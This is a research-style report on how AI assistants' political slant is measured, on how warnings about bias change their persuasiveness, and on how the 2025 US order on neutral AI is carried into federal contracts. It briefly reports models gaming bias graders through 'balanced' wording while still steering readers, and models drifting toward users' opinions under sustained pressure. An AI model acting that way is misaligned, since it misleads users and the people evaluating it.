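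The neutral answers used more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". A model could pick up these words and be rated as less slanted while still steering readers towards the same policy as before. Researchers could check this by asking respondents which policy each answer would lead an undecided reader to support. Grimmer also told Fox Business that the models could follow the instruction but could not judge bias the way people did, which is a problem for companies that use models to grade their own answers.

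Partisans might still prefer an assistant that takes their side. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than Democrats did, and Democrats rated Democratic-slanted answers higher than Republicans did, but both parties and independents gave the highest marks to answers rated as unslanted. This result could be partly circular, because people may call an answer unslanted because they like it, especially if it agrees with them.

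### Balanced answers from newer models

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, avoided this problem by deciding in advance which answers would take a side. They had GPT 5.4 write liberal answers, conservative answers, and balanced answers with a short paragraph for each side. They also collected default answers from five models. Each of the 7,434 American participants gave their own position on four issues and read one randomly chosen answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. Participants then said how far they agreed with statements such as "I approve of this AI response".

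The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The columns divide people by their position on each issue, so a Republican who supports stricter gun laws counts on the liberal side of that issue. The last column is conservative approval minus liberal approval. Some differences look slightly off because of rounding.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Difference |
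|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | +0.26 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | −0.28 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 |

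People gave the highest approval to answers that took their own side, contrary to what Hall's quality ratings suggest. But on each side, approval was only about 0.06 lower for the balanced answer, compared with more than 0.25 lower for an answer from the opposing side. When Stray and colleagues asked whether an answer was fair, the balanced answer did almost as well as the one that agreed with the reader. A company that wants users from both parties therefore has a good reason to offer balance, though a company content with users from one party could gain a little by taking that party's side.

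Balance lowers approval more on some issues than on others. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower for the balanced answer. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all. One wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about school vouchers.

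Grok's default answers showed almost no political slant, but liberals liked them less than any other model's, and conservatives liked them no more than GPT's. An answer with a low slant score, such as a refusal, may still not be one that readers like or find useful.

Companies have since replaced the models that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tested, so the 2025 ranking is a poor guide to today's assistants. Grok ranked as the most left-leaning model in late summer 2025 but had almost no lean in the table, while Gemini went from neutral to leaning liberal. The models may have changed, or the shifts may reflect differences in method. Stray and colleagues measured approval rather than perceived bias, and they took their questions from Reddit posts, many of them politically charged, instead of wording them neutrally. The models in the table are no longer the latest either. Hall says that surveys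 this large are too expensive to run regularly, which makes it hard to keep blind ratings current as new models are released.

### When a true statement looks slanted

An answer can seem slanted and still be accurate. If a model accurately reports evidence that embarrasses one party, readers may call the answer biased, and a company that tried to please them would have to make it less accurate. Hall acknowledges this danger. One of his examples is from February 2024, when a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Musk's tweets had harmed society more. Gemini called both bad and left the choice to the user. Google quickly fixed the problem.

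Westwood, Grimmer and Hall give two reasons to think their results don't come from readers mistaking facts for slant. They chose questions, such as the death penalty, that depend mainly on values and that facts alone can't settle. They also point out that Democrats and independents saw slant on many topics, so Republicans' reactions to unwelcome facts can't explain the whole pattern.

The first reason is strong for the death penalty but weaker for tariffs, where the likely effect on prices is a factual matter. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique of a later newspaper test, argues that ample evidence shows tariffs tend to be harmful, and that most Republicans proudly cited this evidence before Trump. A model that kept reporting the same evidence could seem to have moved left because the Republican Party had changed its position.

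The second reason answers only part of the objection. It rules out that only Republicans see a slant. But a Democrat can recognise that a true statement helps her party, and may report a Democratic slant without thinking the model made a mistake. Agreement between the parties makes it more likely that the slant is visible in the text, but does not show whether the model should have written something else.

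A follow-up could separate slant from error by using questions with well-established answers. Experts would check every statement, and readers of both parties would rate the accurate answers without seeing the models' names. Their ratings would show how often readers mistake accuracy for bias. Hall and his colleagues plan to study questions on which the facts are clear, and Hall suspects that readers may see bias even in a model that just says it is giving them the facts.

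## Experiments that tell people an AI assistant favours one party

Telling people that ChatGPT is biased against their party makes it about 28% less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found this in an experiment with 2,144 Americans that ran from 17 December 2025 to 4 January 2026, reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. The experiment randomly varied what people heard about the assistant, which the blind ratings did not.

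### Four introductions to ChatGPT

The researchers first asked people about six popular economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen, or that tax cuts pay for themselves. The beliefs don't all belong to one party. Among respondents, 93% held at least one with moderate or greater conviction, and each of them then discussed one such belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence.

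Just before the conversation, the control group saw a blank waiting screen. A second group read a general caution that AI systems aim for balance but can still be biased. A third group read a light warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party and that its answers might too. A fourth group read a strong warning, which added true facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

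Republicans and Democrats read opposite things about the same assistant. In the strong warning, Republicans learned that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Biden, while Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. People found both versions believable. In both parties, those who read a warning were more likely than the control group to say ChatGPT was biased against them.

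### How much persuasion the warning removed

Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation, and anyone who switched to the economists' view scored 0. On average, belief fell by 1.20 points in the control group and by 0.86 points in the group that saw the strong warning. The warning therefore reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% (95% interval: 16% to 40%), and most of ChatGPT's influence remained even at the upper end of that interval.

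The warning may have reduced ChatGPT's effect by somewhat more than 28%. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who already agreed with a belief, and some of them would have given a lower score when asked again, even without a conversation. Every participant talked to ChatGPT, so the size of this drift is unknown. If it accounted for 0.20 points in each group, ChatGPT's own effect in the control group was 1.00 point, and the warning reduced it by 34%.

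The strong warning also made complete changes of mind less common. In the control group, 34.4% of people went from at least moderate agreement with the belief to no agreement at all or to the economists' view, compared with 22.1% of those given the strong warning. The warning therefore led about one participant in eight to keep some of a mistaken belief they would otherwise have dropped.

Mentioning Altman's politics added little to the effect. The light warning, a few sentences about which side the training data came from, lowered belief by 0.93 points. The strong warning, which also covered his politics, lowered it by only 0.07 points more. That difference is smaller than its standard error of about 0.085 (√(0.06² + 0.06²), since each average has a standard error of 0.06). The general caution had no detectable effect.

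DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the strong warning had a somewhat larger effect on Democrats, but a difference of that size would often arise by chance. The lack of a clear difference is weak evidence that the parties react alike, because the experiment could detect only a difference about as large as the average effect itself. That effect was 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread), with a standard error of 0.056. Comparing two halves of the sample doubles the standard error to about 0.11, so the effects on the two parties would have had to differ by about 0.22 standard deviations to be detected.

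### Warned people argued more

People who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued more than the control group, and there was little sign that they were more dismissive. The warning therefore doesn't seem to have made them stop listening. To measure how much people argued, DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model read pairs of conversations and pick the one in which the person argued more. Each conversation went through about 30 such comparisons, and a statistical model turned the results into scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses.

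DiGiuseppe and Robison think this pattern best fits motivated reasoning. But people who are told that ChatGPT is biased may question it more only because they want to avoid being misled, as a customer might question a salesman who works on commission. They could also be arguing more because ChatGPT failed to persuade them, since someone it convinces in the first round has little left to dispute in the third.

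The experiment also can't show how many warned people would have ended the conversation, because the researchers paid participants to take part. At home, a person who hears that ChatGPT is against her party can close the window. Some might, since people who received the strong warning were 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions in future.

### From one conversation to trust in AI

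The strong warning lowered general trust in AI assistants by 0.10 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.17. If half the public trusted AI assistants, a fall of that size would reduce the share to about 46%. The warning had a effect three times as large (0.31) on people's ratings of the conversation they had just had with ChatGPT, lowering how persuasive they found its arguments.

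A warning like this would create a partisan gap only if the two parties heard different things. Suppose Republicans hear that ChatGPT is "woke" and Democrats hear nothing. Trust might then fall to 46% among Republicans and stay at 50% among Democrats, a gap of −4 points, which is too small for a poll like YouGov's to detect. If Democrats meanwhile hear about Altman's donation to Trump, trust falls in both parties and the gap stays near zero. Polls that show similar trust in both parties are therefore compatible with political attacks having already lowered trust somewhat in each.

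DiGiuseppe and Robison did not tell any participants that ChatGPT favoured their own party. A single public claim that ChatGPT leans left could both lower Republicans' trust and raise Democrats', producing a wider gap between them.

### Warnings that don't mention a party

People will resist an assistant if they suspect that it is trying to influence them, even when no party is mentioned. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a model instructed to change their views on a political topic. Some participants first read that companies or others can prompt such models to persuade or manipulate, and that the answers may present only one side. The warning cut the change in people's views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%).

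That percentage is larger than DiGiuseppe and Robison's 28%, but the effect in points is smaller. The model in Orchinik and Rand's experiments moved people by only about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning removed roughly 2 of them. DiGiuseppe and Robison's party warning removed 0.34 points on a 0-to-4 scale, which is equivalent to 8.5 points out of 100. ChatGPT's economics lessons were much more persuasive without a warning, so a warning could reduce their effect by more points.

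In one of the experiments, also telling some participants which way the model would argue made no detectable difference. This result and those of DiGiuseppe and Robison suggest that suspicion of a motive matters more than the details. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general caution, which failed, presented AI as designed for balance, while Orchinik and Rand's warning, which worked, presented it as a possible manipulator. A party label is one of several ways to make people suspicious.

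An AI assistant may lose more than a human speaker from being labelled as favouring one party, because people think of AI as better informed and less biased than a person. Research by Tormala and Lu, described by Stanford University (2025), found that this perception makes people more open to an opposing message when they believe AI wrote it.

Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general. The estimated fall was 0.8 points out of 100, with an interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the fall of 0.10 standard deviations in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment would equal 2.5 points, just outside that interval. Naming a party may therefore reduce trust slightly more than a neutral warning does, but the questions and samples differ too much to be sure.

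### Assistants with a party identity

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had an AI assistant represent a political party in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. In September 2025, 1,983 Republicans and Democrats each chose a political issue, wrote down their opinion and discussed it with the assistant. Its first message began with a phrase such as "From the viewpoint of many Republicans, I agree with you." The researchers randomly assigned the assistant to represent either the participant's own party or the other one, and to either agree or disagree with the participant.

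Most people expect their own party to agree with them and the other party to disagree. An assistant broke this expectation if it represented the participant's party but disagreed with them, or represented the other party but agreed. The table compares three of the groups with people whose assistant shared both their party and their opinion. The first column of figures shows affective polarisation, in points on the feeling thermometers.

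| Assistant's party and position | Affective polarisation | Trust in AI | Satisfaction (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same party, disagreed | −3.1 | −0.50 | −0.80 |
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | −0.26 | −0.71 |

Trust was lowest when the assistant's opinion did not match what people expected from its party. The two groups that saw this mismatch averaged −0.47, while the two that did not averaged −0.13 (counting the comparison group as zero), a difference of 0.34 points. By the same method, representing the other party lowered trust by only 0.10 points and disagreeing lowered it by 0.15, so the mismatch mattered more than either party or opinion alone.

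These effects are large. The published standard errors imply that trust scores among otherwise similar participants had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a fall of 0.50 is around two-thirds of a standard deviation. But the fall is measured from the group with the highest trust, and a friendly assistant that shared a person's party and opinion may have raised trust above its usual level. Nobody in the experiment talked to an assistant without a party. Kim and colleagues also had not preregistered the analysis of trust.

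It is also unclear what participants meant by trust. Before the conversation, they were asked whether AI systems give "a fair and accurate representation of what someone thinks or says". They later rated the assistants that broke expectations as poor representatives of their party. A Democrat who hears a "Republican" assistant support strict gun laws may conclude that AI is bad at imitating Republicans but still trust it to explain a tax form.

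### Less hostility at the price of trust

The assistant that people trusted most reduced hostility the least. Agreement from an assistant said to favour the other party reduced affective polarisation by 5.3 points, about 11% of its starting level of 47.5, mainly because people felt warmer towards that party. They also came to see its members' opinions on the issue as closer to their own. Yet they trusted AI less and enjoyed the conversation less than people whose assistant shared their party and opinion.

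A company that chose its assistant's behaviour by user satisfaction would pick the version that shares the user's party and agrees with them, though almost any other version would do more to reduce hostility. The effects on affective polarisation had disappeared when Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,627 of the participants again at least four weeks later. Keeping hostility down would presumably take repeated conversations that people like less and that lower their trust in the assistant.

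The way the assistants disagreed may explain part of the benefit. Only the instructions for disagreeing included the point that people misjudge the parties, with the example that some Democrats support stricter immigration policies. The disagreeing assistants could therefore have reduced hostility by passing on this information, whichever party they represented. They were also polite, and nearly half the people whose own party's assistant disagreed with them thought it had mostly agreed.

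The conflict between the two aims may be easier to avoid than the table suggests, because most of the lost trust came from a mismatch that exists only if an assistant claims a party. An ordinary assistant could tell a Democrat which Republicans share her view on tariffs without pretending to be a Republican. This might not reduce hostility as much, however, if the conversation works only when it feels like meeting a member of the other party.

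### Fact-checks from the other side

An assistant with opposing politics can still change what people believe about the news. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this with 705 people in total. The researchers built a left-leaning and a right-leaning assistant from the same OpenAI model. Each searched only news outlets on its own side, was instructed to reflect that side's principles, and cited fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible.

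Participants rated their trust in each of eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, before and after questioning an assistant about it. In one experiment, 412 people used each of two assistants for four headlines. In the other, 293 people chose which assistant to use.

When an assistant correctly called a headline true, trust in the headline rose by 0.93 points among people who used both assistants and by 1.09 among those who chose one. When it correctly called a headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.78 and 0.85 in the same two groups. These shifts may be slightly too large, since people who have just read a verdict may feel that the researchers expect them to change their rating. But that pressure would be about the same for both assistants, so it shouldn't hide a difference between them.

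Sharing the user's politics made no detectable difference to how well an assistant reduced trust in false headlines. It made a small difference for true headlines, mostly when the headline favoured the party the user opposed. For example, a Democrat was less convinced when an assistant she saw as conservative confirmed news that was good for Republicans. This is sensible, because a partisan source has an obvious reason to confirm good news about its own side. On such headlines, assistants that people saw as moderately distant from their own politics were more convincing than those they saw as very distant.

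Politics had a much clearer effect on which assistant people chose. Among liberals, 89% picked the left-leaning one, while 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. As with Grok and Perplexity on X, people can choose assistants along party lines even if they would have believed either one.

The assistants' mistakes were persuasive too. When an assistant wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about a point, roughly as much as a correct verdict raised it. A warning that makes people more sceptical would reduce the influence of such errors, but it would also reduce the influence of correct verdicts, and both assistants got at least 80% of headlines right. If an assistant were right 90% of the time, a reader who discounted every verdict equally would discount nine correct verdicts for each wrong one.

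### Reconciling the results

In the experiments, telling people that an assistant favoured the party they opposed reduced its influence on them but didn't eliminate it. The size of the reduction seems to vary between experiments, but they also used different labels and topics and measured different outcomes.

| Experiment | What people learned about the assistant | Topic | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
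| DiGiuseppe and Robison | It is biased against their party | Economic beliefs they already held | 28% less persuasion |
| Orchinik and Rand | It may be trying to persuade them | Housing policy and other political issues | 48% less persuasion |
| Kim and colleagues | It represents a party | A political issue they chose | Least trust when party and opinion did not match |
| He and colleagues | It uses left-wing or right-wing news outlets | Recent headlines | Little difference between the assistants |

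Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers describe their results. He and colleagues call the advantage of a politically matched assistant on true headlines negligible. When they compared randomly chosen changes in trust, one from each group, the matched assistant produced the larger rise more often than the smaller one, by 11 percentage points. If the belief changes in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment follow a bell curve, the same measure for their strong warning comes to about 13 points. So their effect, which sounds large when expressed as "28%", is about the same size as the one He and colleagues call negligible. The real disagreement is about false headlines, where the assistant's politics had no visible effect.

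A weaker label could explain that. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people outright that ChatGPT might be biased against their side. The study by He and colleagues only listed outlets such as Fox News or The Guardian and let people infer the bias. Most people noticed which way each assistant leaned, but noticing a bias doesn't always protect people from it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, by Fisher, Feng and colleagues, people made political decisions while talking to a liberal, conservative or unbiased model. Republicans who used the liberal model moved public money towards education and welfare, and according to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, participants who recognised the bias were not immune to it. An explicit warning may work better because it presents the bias as a reason to resist.

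The topic probably also matters. People have often held their views on immigration and jobs for years and have arguments ready to defend them, but few have a settled opinion about a headline they have just seen. Headlines are also easier to check. An assistant can point to a report that the event did or didn't happen, while a claim about the effect of a trade deficit rests on several steps of reasoning, any of which a suspicious reader can dispute.

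Finally, the experiments measure different outcomes. Someone can accept a fact-check from an AI she distrusts, or keep a belief that AI gave her after she stops trusting it. Changing people's opinions also may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the size of the shift in attitudes after conversations with AI did not predict the size of the shift in behaviour, such as signing a petition. A warning that reduces persuasion by 28% on a survey scale could therefore have a larger or smaller effect on votes.

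An experiment that varied both the label and the topic would best separate these explanations. Researchers could tell participants at random that the same fact-checking assistant is left-wing, right-wing or neither, and have each participant ask it about both a new headline and a long-held economic belief. If the label weakened the effect of the assistant's answers about the headline as much as those about the economic belief, the topic would matter little. Renault and colleagues came close to this design when they showed or hid Grok's name, but people associate a famous name with more than a party.

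### What one conversation can't show

None of these experiments measured lasting trust in AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked about it within minutes of the conversation, then told participants that research on AI's political bias was inconclusive, so a later survey of the same people would not have shown how long the effect of an uncorrected warning lasts. Kim and colleagues surveyed participants again after a month, but asked about the parties and not about AI, so it is unclear whether trust in AI recovered as hostility did.

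How fast the effect fades matters because people hear political attacks on AI companies more than once. Suppose someone hears a warning every week and each one lowers trust by 0.10 standard deviations. Ten weeks of warnings would lower trust by a full standard deviation if the effects never faded, but the total loss would never exceed 0.20 if half of the accumulated loss faded before each new warning. The experiments are compatible both with no fading and with fading at that rate.

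Experience could also outweigh the warnings. A bookkeeper who hears that ChatGPT is biased but keeps finding its tax answers correct has good evidence that the bias, if it exists, doesn't affect her work. Someone who asks mainly about politics often has no official guidance to check the answers against. Warnings might therefore do lasting damage to trust in political answers while trust in practical ones recovers.

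To find out whether warnings of political bias change how people use an AI assistant, researchers would have to follow regular users for months, send the warnings to a random half, and record what users ask as well as how much they say they trust the assistant. Such a study could also count the people who stop using it. Those people matter most for political sorting, because someone who leaves ChatGPT over its supposed politics no longer sees the answers that might have changed her mind.

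## The US rule on politically neutral AI and the rival ways to test for it

An executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025 allows US federal agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Neither the order nor the later guidance sets a test of neutrality. Companies, researchers and journalists have built their own tests, and a model can rank first in one and last in another.

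### Whom the order binds

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), applies to civilian and military departments, independent agencies and government-owned corporations. It binds AI companies only through their contracts with these bodies. Trump wrote that the federal government should be wary of regulating how models work when it isn't the buyer, so OpenAI can sell private customers a version of ChatGPT with any political slant. But a company that adjusts its model to keep a government contract may find it cheaper to give everyone the adjusted version.

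Agencies must choose models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". Truth-seeking means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledges uncertainty when evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means a model does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

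Whether a developer has broken this ban on partisan judgments depends on what it intended and disclosed, which tests of slant don't measure. If a model leans left only because its training text did, the developer didn't intend the lean and has arguably not broken the ban, however one-sided the answers. A developer who deliberately gave a model conservative instructions could comply by publishing them. The order lets sellers meet the disclosure requirement by releasing the model's system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model), its specifications or its test results.

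The order's examples are less even-handed than its wording. DEI is the only dogma it names, and its definition of DEI includes ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. All three of its examples of bad behaviour are complaints from the right. One model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in images, another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements, and a third put avoiding misgendering above preventing a nuclear apocalypse. A deliberate conservative slant would also break the rule, but the order gives no example of one.

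If a seller breaks the rule and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the seller for the cost of removing the model.

### From the order to the contracts

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued instructions for carrying out the order in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025) requires agencies to put the two principles into every new contract for a language model and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there where practicable. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

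Sellers show compliance mainly through paperwork. Each must provide a policy on acceptable uses, a "card" describing the model, help for users and a way to report biased answers. None of these has to include a test of political slant. An agency can request more, such as the system prompt, details of content filters and the results of bias tests, particularly for a model that will answer the public. The budget office gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a bias test, but does not specify any prompts or a pass mark. Writing in the legal publication Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

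The guidance does not cover agencies' work on tests and standards for general use, so it does not instruct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, to measure political slant. Agencies have therefore had to write their own definitions.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a contract clause under which a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless a user requests a particular perspective. The clause names no specific dogma, and it covers the model's behaviour regardless of what the developer intended, so a lean inherited from training text would violate it. Contractors must test for slant, using prompt pairs where feasible, and check compliance again every year. If the department finds slant, they must correct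 it at their own expense, and the department can withhold payment if they don't.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, began with a stricter text and then retreated. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, named DEI and omitted the exception for judgments that users prompt or can readily see. It also let the government test a model at any time with its own benchmarks and keep the methods secret, so a contractor could fail a test it had never seen.

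A revised draft of GSA's AI clause in June drew more than 75 comments. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes complaints about vague definitions. A contractors' coalition argued that firms supplying another company's model can't guarantee its neutrality. The software trade group BSA said the principles were infeasible to implement. ACT (2026), another trade group, asked GSA to clarify that ordinary training data choices would not count as violations.

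GSA dropped most of the neutrality language from the clause it issued at the end of September. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, and the clause no longer bans partisan judgments. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. The clause took full effect on 19 October.

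One day later, a Pentagon official sent purchasing staff templates for writing the principles into contracts and reminded them that compliance is mandatory. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that staff can adapt the language to the risk of each purchase. That flexibility may suit a department that buys everything from chat tools to planning software, but it also allows the rule to vary more from contract to contract.

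The table shows how the meaning of neutrality has changed from one document to the next.

| Document | Date | What neutrality requires |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of dogmas "such as DEI"; no intentional partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them |
| Office of Management and Budget | December 2025 | The same, without naming DEI |
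| GSA, first draft | March 2026 | Names DEI; no exception for judgments the user prompts or can see |
| Department of Energy | May 2026 | No systematic favour or disfavour to any party, ideology or viewpoint by default |
| GSA, clause as issued | September 2026 | No definition; the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

### How the tests work

A prompt-pair test sends a model two mirror-image requests, for example to argue for stricter gun laws and to argue for looser ones. A person or another model then compares the answers for length, strength of argument, warnings and refusals. The model counts as even-handed if it helps equally well with both requests, even if each answer is completely one-sided.

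OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of their own models. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, each company assembled a set of political prompts, ran them through its models and had an AI model grade the answers. OpenAI looks for five kinds of bias. Anthropic measures "even-handedness" and released its materials for others to use. Anthropic also reported how well Claude Opus 4.5 presented opposing perspectives and how often it refused to answer.

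AI grading makes these tests cheap enough to repeat for every new model. But Hall, who wrote the essay, argues that a slanted model may not recognise its own slant, and that models' ratings often differ from those of ordinary Americans. He also doubts that the public will believe a company that grades its own product. Anthropic has released its test materials, which partly addresses his concerns because critics can rerun the test with a different grader. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that OpenAI gave little detail on how it developed its 500 prompts and no way to reproduce its work.

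Researchers at Brookings, a think tank, gave seven assistants two quizzes designed to place people on a political scale. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements about economic and social issues, and Pew's Political Typology Quiz has 16 questions. The researchers put each question in a new chat, told the assistant to choose one of the listed answers, and repeated the instruction up to five times if it refused. They collected three responses to each question and entered the most common one into the quiz.

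Most mainstream assistants came out left of centre, as they had in earlier research. Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass Test, but on Pew's quiz it was still an "establishment liberal". Gemini consistently refused to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused much more often than its predecessor and sometimes called its choice arbitrary.

Quizzes force a model to make choices that ordinary users rarely ask for, and those choices may mean little. Arya, an assistant that the right-wing platform Gab built to be conservative, landed in the most conservative category of Pew's quiz. Yet its responses varied on 34 of the 80 questions, more than one would expect from a person with firm political views.

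The Washington Post put political questions modelled on those of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall to six models and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These percentages fit a set of 30 questions, in which case Claude and Grok were only one answer apart.

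*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* objects that the Post limited answers to 30 words in ninth-grade language, which almost no real user does. This penalises a model that would have given the other side in its second paragraph. Balance is still possible within the limit, since Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers, but the test measures which arguments a model puts first more than what people normally read.

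Tests that count the sides a model presents also reward balance on questions where it may not be warranted. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Decoder adds that right-leaning positions on some of the topics conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. On such questions, a model that gives both sides to satisfy the order's neutrality principle may violate the order's truth-seeking principle.

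### One pair of answers, three results

The same pair of answers can pass one test of neutrality and fail another. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it agrees with each of two opposite statements, "Public money should pay for private schooling" and "Public money should not pay for private schooling", and why. Both times, the model declines to take a side, then gives one reason for public funding, that poorer families would have more choice, and three against it: public schools would lose money, private schools face less scrutiny, and much of the money would go to families who would have paid anyway.

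| Method | What the tester records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counting one-sided answers | Both answers contain arguments from each side | Pass |
| Prompt pair | Three reasons for the user who opposes funding, one for the user who supports it | Fail |
| Political quiz | No option chosen, even after repeated requests | No score |

If the model gave in and picked options, it could oppose public funding both times and score two left-leaning answers out of two on the quiz, even if it had offered three equally good reasons on each side. It would still pass the test that counts one-sided answers, because its reasons were balanced. It would also pass the prompt-pair test if the grader compared only the arguments, but might fail if the grader also compared the model's conclusions.

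Real models get similarly contradictory results. The company Vetto tested neutrality in conversations of 26 to 30 messages. One model played a user with a particular political outlook in 54 scenarios, and a panel of four models judged the replies against 11 criteria. The table compares the pass rates with the Post's results for the same four models.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments (The Washington Post) | Passed long conversation (Vetto) |
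|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 34% |

Grok, Claude and GPT-5.5 rank in the same order in both tests, but Gemini goes from clearly the best to roughly level with the worst. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the 42-point difference between Grok and Gemini in Vetto's test, which used 54 scenarios, has a margin of error of about 17 points.

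The length of the conversation probably matters more. The most common failure in Vetto's test was that a model drifted towards the user's opinion under sustained pressure. A model can present both sides when someone first asks and still shift towards the user's view by the twentieth message. The Post could not detect this because it tested short single answers. An agency buying a tool that answers one question at a time might prefer Gemini, while one buying an assistant for long discussions might prefer Grok.

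Arya's results also conflict. It was the most conservative assistant in Brookings' quizzes, but half its answers to the Post contained only left-leaning arguments. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests, or it may have trained Arya to choose conservative options without changing the arguments it gives when it explains an issue.

Tests that combine several criteria are harder still to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which 90% of four assistants' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error, so most of the failing answers had some other fault. A buyer could learn little about political slant from the 90% figure.

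### Whether a shared standard is possible

The practical argument for a shared standard is that buyers can't enforce a requirement they can't measure, and it also appeals to people who dislike the order. Brookings considers true neutrality unattainable and opposes pressure to make models more conservative, but it recommends a common measure of bias that outsiders can apply, so that nobody has to rely on companies' own tests. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that objected to GSA's principles, said "we very much do want to evaluate them for bias". Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports McSherry's complaint that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

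Even with an agreed definition, a test would need many questions to apply a pass mark fairly. Suppose an agency accepted a model only if no more than 20% of its answers were one-sided. With 30 questions, a model whose true rate was exactly 20% could easily score between 5% and 35%. To reduce that margin of error from 15 points to 3, the agency would need about 700 questions (0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.015²). OpenAI's 500 prompts would come close to that margin.

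Critics think the missing definition is a bigger problem than the length of the test. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined three other organisations in urging GSA to remove the principles from its June draft. They argued that GSA had not explained how developers should measure "objectivity" or "historical accuracy", so officials would have wide discretion over which models comply. Developers might then alter their models to suit whichever administration was in office.

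The choice of questions alone gives officials considerable power. In the blind ratings by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, people saw Gemini 2.5 Pro as leaning left on six topics and right on three. An official could fail the model as either too liberal or too conservative by choosing which of those topics to test. If the questions were secret, Google could not show that the selection was unfair.

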